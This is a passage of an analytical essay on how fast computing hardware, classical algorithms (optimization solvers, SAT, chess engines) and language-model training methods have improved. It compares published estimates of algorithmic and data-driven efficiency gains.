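The supply of computing power has grown much faster than the chips have improved. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, a factor of 16, while performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, the improvement in performance per dollar accounts for about a quarter of the growth in computing power sold, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Kurzweil was right that people would spend much more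 on computing as it became more useful. So far, the money has mostly bought more chips and has not made performance per dollar improve at an accelerating rate.

### The remaining room and the successors to silicon

Computers could in principle become far more energy-efficient. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. Nvidia's B200 performs about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations a second and draws roughly 1,000 watts, which works out to about $2.2 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would still use about 75,000 times the minimum energy.

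Silicon transistors will stop improving long before that point, because their signals have to be much stronger than random thermal noise and much of the energy goes into charging the wires between them. Energy efficiency is also improving fairly slowly. The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, a gain of about 32% a year.

Chips are closer to the limit on size than to the limit on energy, but not as close as names such as "2-nanometer" suggest, because these names no longer describe any part of the chip. Neighboring transistors on the most advanced chips are still more than 40 nanometers apart, nearly two hundred times the distance between silicon atoms. However, some layers inside the transistor are already only a few atoms thick and can't get much thinner.

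Kurzweil expected a successor to Moore's law to be ready by now. At a meeting recorded in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that at least twenty paradigms were candidates to replace it, though nobody could tell which would succeed. He favored carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms that can work as transistors.

No other material has replaced silicon in commercial processors. Researchers at MIT built a working 16-bit processor from about 14,000 nanotube transistors in 2019, whereas an Nvidia Blackwell processor has about 208 billion transistors. A major obstacle is that about a third of nanotubes grow as metallic conductors, which a transistor can't switch off. In 2025 a Chinese team made a 32-bit processor with about 5,900 transistors from molybdenum disulfide, a material three atoms thick. Quantum computers promise large speed-ups only for particular problems,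 so they are not a general replacement for ordinary chips. Light already carries data between machines, but it has not replaced electronics for general computing.

Chips are now built in three dimensions, but more modestly than Kurzweil imagined. Flash memory has hundreds of layers of storage cells, and the fast memory in AI chips consists of stacked slices of silicon. Stacking has not kept computing on the accelerating path he expected, though his forecast of a sixth paradigm came true if stacking counts as one.

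His own account of the transistor suggests why the other candidates are slow to arrive. Transistors were already being sold in radios when vacuum tubes reached their limits, so manufacturers had been paid to improve them before computers needed them. A new material today has to compete with silicon, which has had sixty years of refinement and has a supply chain built around it. Stacked memory and optical links now earn money in data centers, which pays for their improvement, but nanotube processors have no comparable market.

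## Classical algorithms: theory, solvers and chess

If a programmer finds a way to reach the same answer in a hundredth of the steps, existing computers can produce it a hundred times faster. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records of such gains in logic problems, games, factoring, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning. It found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as faster hardware. Most of the gains were small, and together they added up to fairly smooth progress from year to year.

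Grace hoped to learn how an intelligence explosion might unfold, and smooth curves suggest that progress in software need not depend on rare insights. But Grace warned that people tend to write about the algorithms that improve fastest. In competitions for logic solvers, performance rose by only 5–15% a year, while surveys of problems chosen in hindsight found much faster progress. Later studies confirmed that software gains can rival hardware gains. They also found that the gains differ enormously between problems, and that part of the smoothness comes from averaging.

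### Gains that grow with the problem

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced the selection problem by starting from textbooks. They picked 11 fields of computing from the courses of 20 leading universities and took one textbook per field for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed. They identified 113 "families" of algorithms from the problems presented as important in these 57 books. Each family is a set of methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers for improvements.

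Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, even for large problems. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, because someone replaced a method whose number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. One example is finding the best way to arrange data in a search tree, where the obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a method that takes about $n^2$ steps for $n$ items, and in the same year Hu and Tucker found one that takes about $n \log n$. Nobody had found a better exact method by 2021.

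The value of such a discovery depends on how large a problem people want to solve. If a method that takes $n^2$ steps gives way to one that takes $n \log_2 n$, the number of steps falls by a factor of

$$\frac{n^2}{n \log_2 n} = \frac{n}{\log_2 n}.$$

The speedup is about 100-fold for a thousand items and about 50,000-fold for a million. Spread over 40 years, the same discovery would look like progress of 12% a year on the small problem and 31% on the large one. Sherry and Thompson found this dependence on problem size across their whole sample.

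| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

Hardware and algorithms therefore make each other more valuable. A computer that is a thousand times faster lets the $n^2$ method handle only about 32 times as many items in the same time, but lets the $n \log n$ method handle several hundred times as many. As people took on larger problems, older algorithmic discoveries became more valuable without further work. Some improvements to neural networks depend on scale in a similar way.

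Progress in theory came in large, infrequent steps and did not accelerate. The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s but a smaller share in each later decade. Some algorithms had been proven optimal, and others may have run out of easy improvements. Researchers may also have turned to approximate methods, which the study excludes. AI-made proofs in 2026 improved results on a few problems that theorists had been stuck on for decades, so at least some of the remaining families could still be improved.

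Sherry and Thompson counted an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with problem size. An algorithm can meet this standard and still be useless in practice. The theoretically fastest ways to multiply matrices have so much overhead that nobody uses them, though this was unusual in the 65% of algorithm families that were checked. The count also leaves out changes that speed up typical cases, use memory better or divide the work among processors. Developers of commercial solvers spend much of their time on such changes.

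### Thirty years of unused theory

A mixed-integer program is the problem of finding the best plan under linear constraints when some of the quantities must be whole numbers. An airline can't assign half a plane to a route, for example. Solvers first drop the whole-number requirement, which leaves a much easier problem called a linear program. If the answer contains 2.5 planes, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most two planes and another with at least three, and keeps splitting until it has found the best plan and ruled out all others.

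Extra constraints, called cutting planes, shorten the search. If $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers and $x + y \le 1.5$, then $x + y$ is at most 1. Adding the constraint $x + y \le 1$ removes fractional answers without losing any valid plan.

In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) reran twelve versions of the commercial solver CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 real problems using identical machines. The average speed-ups between successive versions multiply to more than 29,000.

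The biggest step, slightly more than tenfold, came in 1998. Mathematicians had been developing cutting planes and related techniques for about thirty years, and two groups had shown in the 1980s that they worked on practical problems. Commercial developers had used almost none of this work until the CPLEX team added as many of the ideas as it could. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) links the jump to cutting planes, including a new implementation of a type Ralph Gomory had invented decades earlier. Another step, of nearly 5.5 times, came when developers perfected the dual simplex algorithm, which dates from 1954.

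On a logarithmic scale, these two releases account for about 39% of the total gain, and the other nine steps averaged about a factor of two each. Even the large steps relied mainly on existing ideas, so a team or an AI system that could only read the literature and implement it well could have produced the largest jump.

Linear programming shows that a new method can also revive an old one. By the mid-1980s, many people thought that software based on the simplex algorithm of 1947 had little room left to improve. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a practical and quite different method, which led to a new class of solvers and renewed interest in the simplex algorithm. Between 1988 and 2004, linear programming software became about 3,300 times faster, while computers became about 1,600 times faster. Bixby saw essentially no progress in the standard algorithms between 2004 and 2012.

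### Old and new solvers on the same machines

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared solvers from the start and end of that period on the same modern computer. The newer software was about nine times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs. Separate tests showed that hardware had become about 20 times faster.

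A 50-fold gain over two decades is 22% a year, far slower than the trend in Bixby's data. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes that trend as a doubling every 13 months for 21 years, and notes that the trend looks smooth partly because it averages many problems.

Much of the difference comes from problems that the old solvers couldn't finish. Koch and colleagues calculated the factor of 50 only from problems that both generations could solve within a day. In one standard collection of 240 problems, the old solvers failed on 149, which the new ones solved in an average of 104 seconds. If a failure counts as finishing at the time limit, the speed-up on this collection is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Bixby's comparisons of successive versions included problems that only one of the two could solve, so the set changed from step to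 step and the factor of 29,000 doesn't describe any fixed set of problems. The same caution applies to the 780,000-fold software gain between 1991 and 2015 that *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) quotes.

Dividing the credit among individual techniques is also hard. Koch and colleagues explain that some techniques make others more effective, while some partly compensate for another when a developer switches it off. An experiment with SAT solvers shows how much these interactions matter.

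A SAT solver looks for a way to set true-or-false variables so that every condition, or "clause", in a list holds. The older approach, DPLL, guesses a value, follows the consequences and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. In the late 1990s developers added clause learning, in which the solver works out which combination of choices caused a contradiction and adds a clause that rules it out for the rest of the search.

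In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019, allowing 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. They also tested simple programs that Knuth wrote in a uniform style without special tuning.

| Solver | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 1996–2003, average | 53 | 80 |
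| Three solvers from 2016–2019, average | 94 | 191 |
| Knuth, DPLL | 6 | 4 |
| Knuth, DPLL with preprocessing | 4 | 45 |
| Knuth, clause learning | 31 | 98 |
| Knuth, clause learning with preprocessing | 31 | 104 |

New software on the old computer solved somewhat more problems than old software on the new computer, so software and hardware contributed about equally. On the 2019 computer, moving from DPLL to clause learning added 94 problems, and the modern solvers' refinements added 93 more. On the 1999 computer, clause learning added only 25 and the refinements added 63. This comparison is rough because the last problems to be solved are harder than the first, and because the "clause learning" solvers also included new data structures and better rules for choosing the next guess.

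The credit for clause learning also depends on the order in which we add the techniques. On the newer computer, preprocessing, which simplifies a problem before the search starts, let DPLL solve 41 more problems but added only six when clause learning was already in use. Clause learning therefore adds 94 solved problems if it comes first and 59 if it comes after preprocessing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise describes progress in integer programming as cumulative, with no single technique that explains it.

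Solvers were still improving with every release in 2020, although Koch and colleagues report that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems. No leading solver used graphics processors at the time. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019, slides updated in 2026), Mittelmann reports that the fastest solver on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor averaged 21 seconds on a set of linear programs, compared with 25 seconds for the fastest on an Intel processor. If solving on graphics processors becomes the next method, its early lead will have been small.

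### Chess

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress since 1951, when Alan Turing published the first program that could play a full game. The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating. A player who is $d$ points stronger than the opponent should score, on average,

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, with half a point for a draw. A lead of 100 points means a score of 64%.

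For decades the best chess programs had two main parts. A search examined moves and replies, and skipped lines that couldn't affect the choice. An evaluation function then scored the positions where the search stopped, using rules that experts wrote by hand, such as the value of each piece and the safety of the king. Programmers refined both parts. Grace found that programs gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades, and that roughly half of the gain came from faster hardware.

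In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the hand-written evaluation with a large neural network trained on games the program played against itself. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, while examining far fewer positions. Volunteers then built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same principles.

Stockfish's developers kept their own search and put a much smaller network inside it. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, from August 2020, the design came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. A typical move changes only a little of the position, so the engine recomputes only part of the network and can run fast enough on an ordinary processor. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that the network still roughly halved the search speed, but the engine became about 90 Elo stronger. The whole release, which also included tuning of the rest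 of the engine, gained 130 Elo, according to Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

Stockfish used both the network and its hand-written evaluation for three years. *Stockfish NNUE* describes a hybrid that used the network when the two sides had roughly equal material and the hand-written rules otherwise, which added about 20 points. For version 14, the developers trained the network on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions more evaluated by Stockfish itself. They deleted the hand-written evaluation in August 2023. By then it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's documentation as quoted on Lichess.

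| Change or period | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|
| Best programs over four decades to 2013, including faster hardware | About 50 a year |
| Stockfish 7 to 14, 2016–2021 | About 80 a year |
| Network added to Stockfish, August 2020 | About 90 at once |
| Stockfish 15 to 18, 2022–2026 | Under 40 a year |

The new evaluation's lead grew from about 90 points to about 250 in three years, so refinement after the switch added more than the switch did. The gap probably widened partly because developers had little reason to keep improving the old evaluation.

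The switch didn't raise the yearly gain for long. Stockfish 16 was up to 50 Elo points stronger than version 15, and the next three versions gained up to 46, 46 and 44 points. These figures may be too high, since matches between versions of the same engine tend to exaggerate gains. But top engines draw many of their games, which makes further Elo points harder to gain. Measured by computing time, progress remained fast. Stockfish 17 needs at most a sixth of the time that version 14 needed for analysis of about the same quality. The two versions are about three years apart, so efficiency doubled roughly every 15 months.

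Some of this progress depends on bigger computers. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) proposes measuring how much less computing power a new engine needs to beat an old one, and how much more the old engine needs to beat the new one. If the second factor is much larger, developers have partly been adapting their software to bigger machines. A contributor who had run related tests replied that Leela gains slightly more than conventional engines from extra computing power and does worse when computing power is scarce. SAT solvers show the same pattern. The winner of a 2019 competition solved the most problems on the 2019 computer but the fewest of the three modern solvers on the 1999 one.

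Developers also need computing power to find improvements. Stockfish's team tested the new network in 60,000 games, which measured its advantage to within about two points. A test of that size could not detect an improvement of half a point, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many games. The project therefore tests ideas on tens of thousands of processor cores. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that progress in five areas of computing, including chess, depended on exponential growth in computing power.

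Hanson suggested a reason in his Overcoming Bias post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but researchers can explore most of them only once hardware improves. If he is right, an AI that proposed a hundred times as many refinements to Stockfish would not speed up the project unless it could also test far more of them or predict which ones would work.

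## Language-model training since 2012

Developers can improve a language model by using more computing power to train it or by using that power more efficiently. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Researchers measure gains in efficiency by estimating how much compute an older method would need to match a newer one. If it would need three times as much, the newer method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Most of the research covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers usually measure performance by the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better.

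### A steady exponential

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law, a formula for how the loss $L$ falls as a model's number of parameters $N$ and its amount of training data $D$ grow:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as a larger $N$ and $D$, and that this effect grows exponentially with time. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, though later work often quotes this figure for the whole period since 2012. Forecasters still rely on the estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026),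 for example, uses it as one of four inputs.

Besiroglu told MIT CSAIL that algorithms had probably improved at a "roughly constant rate". In this account, the Transformer was important but not dominant, with a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2. That was about a fifth of the total algorithmic gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so better algorithms contributed roughly 42% of the combined growth.

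The steadiness comes partly from the method, because the formula allows only one growth rate for the whole period. When Ho and colleagues let the rate change once, most choices of year made little difference. The exception was 2017, when the Transformer was introduced. Progress looked much faster after that year, but there are few earlier models to compare.

The total is also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over nine years implies gains of 17 million-fold and 190-fold, respectively. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation and found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

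Another problem is that laboratories choose how much data to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that a laboratory with better methods may need less data to build a competitive model. If so, comparisons of published models underestimate how much extra data helps, and therefore greatly overestimate how much extra data would match any improvement over time. $\beta$ is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues, so as a first rough estimate, their rate of progress is nine times too high.

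If that applied to the whole trend, the gain of 22,000 would shrink to about 3. Whitfill warns that the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons, and the bias would go in the opposite direction if the laboratories with the best methods also had the most data. Experiments are still needed because the possible error is so large.

### Small gains from separate changes

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations behind the trend. They trained a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, then ran ablations, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed.

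| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer training procedure, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying these gains would exaggerate their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to approximate the 2017 Transformer, the older design needed only 1.33 times as much compute, whereas the separate estimates for those components multiply to 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than in the Model T. Techniques in SAT solvers interact similarly.

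They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the main kind of recurrent network before 2017. At this small scale, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was a factor of 7.9. From other studies they took factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying the four factors gives about 76, which is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 290.

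### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. In each case the loss followed a curve of the form

$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-a},$$

where $C$ is training compute. The exponent $a$ was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for a Transformer in the style of 2017 and 0.093 for a modern one. A larger exponent means that extra compute lowers the loss faster. If a Transformer trains with compute $C$ and an LSTM needs $G$ times as much to reach the same loss, setting the two curves equal gives

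$$G \propto C^{\,a_T/a_L - 1},$$

with $a_T$ for the Transformer and $a_L$ for the LSTM. For the modern Transformer the power is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

Correcting how developers split compute between model size and training data also became more valuable with scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law and advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that size and data should grow about equally. By the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix, following the older advice raises the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at $10^{20}$ operations and about 18 at $10^{24}$.

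Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the training budget they assume for 2023.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the logarithmic gain | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% | Yes |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% | Yes |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% | No |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% | |

These figures come from the 2026 revision. In the November 2025 version, Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930. Changes whose value depends on scale make up close to 90% of the logarithmic gain in both versions (88% in the revision).

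The 88% includes the Chinchilla correction, which counts as a gain within the paradigm because it changed how developers used the Transformer without replacing it. The change of architecture alone accounts for 72%, and refinements, including Chinchilla, account for 28%.

In these experiments, the Transformer removed a limit and also changed the slope of progress, since each increase in compute lowers the loss further than it would have with an LSTM. Sherry and Thompson found the same pattern in classical algorithms.

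The gain therefore depends on both the new architecture and the growth in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version's figures to separate the two. With compute rising as it actually did, the total gain reaches 21,400 by 2025, but with compute held at $10^{18}$ operations it is only 155. Most of that 155 still comes from replacing the LSTM.

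### Progress measured against different models

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older model serves as the reference. If developers only trained larger versions of one design each year, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, and invented nothing new, the compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs would still grow, because the gap widens as compute rises. According to the fitted curves, a 3.5-fold yearly increase in compute would be enough to make that gain grow by about 63% a year.

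Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain stays at 2 when the comparison is with dense Transformers, which use all their parameters on every piece of text. With that baseline, the same models show progress of 0% a year.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% is how much extra compute someone still using LSTMs would need each year to keep up. It does not show whether next year's training method will be better than this year's. Measured progress against LSTMs could stay rapid indefinitely even if training methods stopped improving.

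One sudden change could produce a smooth exponential because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. Compute grew fairly steadily, so the effect of the switch was spread over many years. Ho and colleagues' formula made the Transformer's gain almost the same at every scale, 6.6 at $10^{22}$ operations and 7.2 at $10^{25}$, so any further growth in its advantage would have appeared as general progress over time.

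Ho and colleagues had warned that some innovations might help only large models. Gundlach and colleagues describe a mechanism for this effect and roughly estimate its size. They conclude that algorithms improve through rare jumps between architectures, separated by long periods of modest refinement, and that future gains may also depend on new architectures.

### Doubts about the extrapolation

The figure of 352 depends on how well an LSTM would perform at a scale far beyond the experiments. Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, notes in an Epoch AI newsletter that the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ operations. The estimate for 2023 therefore extrapolates the curve by about five orders of magnitude.

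Small errors in the exponents greatly change the total gain over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller while keeping the curves fixed at $10^{16}$ operations, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that fixed point, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the finding about the main sources of progress is more robust than the estimate of the total.

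The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline, since it had only one layer. Gundlach and colleagues tested two layers and got worse results at every scale they tried. But earlier research had found that single-layer LSTMs do better at small scales, so the test can't rule out that deeper ones would catch up in larger runs. Researchers also spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper scaling curve, which would mean that the change of architecture accounts for less of the improvement.

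However, the short training passages favor the LSTM. Each contained only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a Transformer's ability to look back at earlier words is most useful in long texts. The Transformer's advantage might have been larger with longer passages.

Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, based on earlier studies, and did not test it. But Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the gain over dense Transformers grows with compute. They predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at $10^{22}$ operations. To check this, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters at a time. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens.

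*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) found an even larger advantage, a factor of 20 at $10^{20}$ operations and more than 40 beyond $10^{25}$. In earlier studies, the advantage had shrunk as models grew. The paper attributes this to the design of those studies, which kept the amount of training data fixed for larger models and made each expert as large as the layer it replaced.

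These results support the general claim that gains depend on scale, but they weaken the contrast between 63% and 0%. If the advantage of mixture-of-experts models doubles over five orders of magnitude of compute, as Krajewski and colleagues' figures suggest, it grows by about 8% a year when compute rises 3.5-fold annually. The results also weaken the conclusion that only a new architecture can change the slope. Mixture-of-experts models are still Transformers, so if they count as a refinement, then refinements can have effects that grow with scale.

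### Better training data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Loss is a poor way to compare datasets because it depends on how closely the test text resembles the training text. To see what better data contributes, researchers have to measure what models can do.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that better data explains much of the progress people credit to algorithms. He compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Qwen3 performs far better, although the two have nearly identical architectures and training set-ups. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of artificial text about mathematics, code and factual questions. Millidge likens this to coaching a child for an exam. He expects that Llama 2 would still be better at recalling obscure forum posts,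 which no benchmark measures.

In September 2026, researchers directly compared the contributions of data and methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to $10^{19}$ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for the same change in recipe.

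On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two thirds of the sum of these gains. The two gains overlap, and as with the ablations, the separate gains are a poor guide to the combined one. Changing both at once improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44.

Training data has improved mostly through refinement. Newer datasets draw on more of the web and use better filters, including programs trained to predict which pages will improve a model. An AI system could do much of this work, since it can try a filter, train a small model on the remaining pages and measure the result.

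The gain of 12.0 may not carry over to the largest models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit most from carefully selected text. Large models need so much text that, under strict filtering, the same pages must be repeated many times in training. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became harmful when compute was high enough. Most of the collections in the 2026 experiment were also selected from the same archive of web pages, and selecting from a fixed stock of text can produce only limited gains. The experiment did not test artificial text or material written by paid experts, which could enlarge that stock.

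The gain of 3.7 from recipes may be equally unrepresentative, but as an underestimate. Many changes to models since 2019 were meant to keep very large training runs stable or to handle long texts, so they bring little benefit in a small experiment.

### Narrow and broad estimates

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the Transformer itself, have probably been worth less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He includes better architectures and training procedures, but not better data, methods for handling long texts, or engineering for particular chips. Byrnes describes himself as far from an expert, and he took many of his figures from Gundlach and colleagues, so his estimate does not independently confirm theirs.

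Byrnes checks the estimate against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Training GPT-2 cost about \$43,000. Seven years later, training nanochat costs \$73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6, better core algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to be plausible and did not measure them separately. The example shows that training costs can fall quickly even if core algorithms improve slowly.

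Byrnes also doubts that engineering can sustain exponential gains, because there are firm limits to how fully chips can be used and how short number formats can get. When a company buys more chips, its efficiency often drops until engineers solve the problems this creates. An analyst who counts that recovery as an efficiency gain will count part of the growth in compute twice.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gives a much higher estimate. His personal best guess is that better software of all kinds cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Unlike Byrnes's figure, this includes improvements in data and in everything after pretraining, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

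Ho bases the guess on several estimates, most of which compare models' capabilities rather than their loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Its main method gives an improvement by a factor of 6 a year, and an alternative statistical method gives 20. Direct comparisons between models of similar ability give factors from 2 to 400. In another comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored far higher than GPT-3 on a general-knowledge test after training with about the same compute, which implies an improvement by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

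Comparing pairs of models like this can give badly wrong estimates of the rate of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month, training efficiency would improve by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, can also inflate estimates of efficiency gains. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, but the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which this method requires. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but does much less to extend what the best models can do.

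Ho is uneasy that his figure implies a million-fold difference in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later with a broadly similar design. He suspects that better data and gains from scale explain most of the difference, but isn't sure they are large enough to do so. He also notes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

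Byrnes and Ho can therefore both be roughly right. If core algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year and all software by a factor of 10, data and later training must account for the remaining factor of almost 8. That would be a large contribution, and it is the part of the estimate with the least direct evidence.

### Refinement at a fixed scale

The nanoGPT speedrun is a cleaner test of steady progress, because contestants are not allowed to use a bigger model or better data. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that they have cut the compute needed to train a model like the smallest GPT-2 about 30-fold, which is a factor of 1.6 a year when spread over the seven years since GPT-2. Most records improved modestly on the previous one, and none of the changes clearly became more valuable with scale. The gains were slightly smaller for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

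The contest began in 2024, so this figure is an average over a longer period, not a yearly record. Some tricks suit only the contest. Still, the result suggests that the earlier experiments missed part of the progress. Between 2019 and 2023, the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested account for a gain of 2.85, while the average rate from the speedrun implies 6.77. Gundlach thinks some of this gap comes from contestants tuning their methods to the target, and some of the rest from innovations missing from the experiments.

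The available estimates differ less once we separate them by what they hold fixed.

| Estimate | Years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, published models of all sizes | 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, with compute rising | 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Speedrun, fixed model size and data | 2019–2026 | 1.6 |
| Recipes and data together, up to $10^{19}$ operations | 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
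| Recipes alone, up to $10^{19}$ operations | 2019–2025 | 1.24 |
| Byrnes, core algorithms beyond the Transformer | 2018–2026 | 1.3 |

At a fixed scale, the estimates range from a factor of about 1.2 to 1.6 a year. This progress is steady, like that described in the 2024 study, but much slower. Over ten years, a factor of 1.6 a year compounds to about 110, and 2.8 a year compounds to almost 30,000. Most of the difference between those totals came from one change of architecture and from compute budgets large enough to exploit it. Forecasters who project the faster rate therefore assume, usually without saying so, that compute will keep growing and that the present architecture has further advantages that will appear at larger scale.

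The slower rate understates refinement in one respect, because much of the work within the Transformer paradigm made larger training runs possible without reducing the number of operations. Engineers found ways to split a model across thousands of chips, keep training stable, and compute attention without constantly waiting for memory. A measure of compute-equivalent gain captures almost none of this work and treats the extra compute as an outside input. Without these improvements, the Transformer's advantage at $10^{22}$ operations would have been unattainable. Nobody has estimated how much of the million-fold growth in training compute depended on them.

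It is also unclear whether any of these rates apply to reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably grow with scale, because models learn from their successful attempts and small models often have none. No experiment has yet measured how these gains change with scale the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

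## The speed-ups in AI progress since 2024

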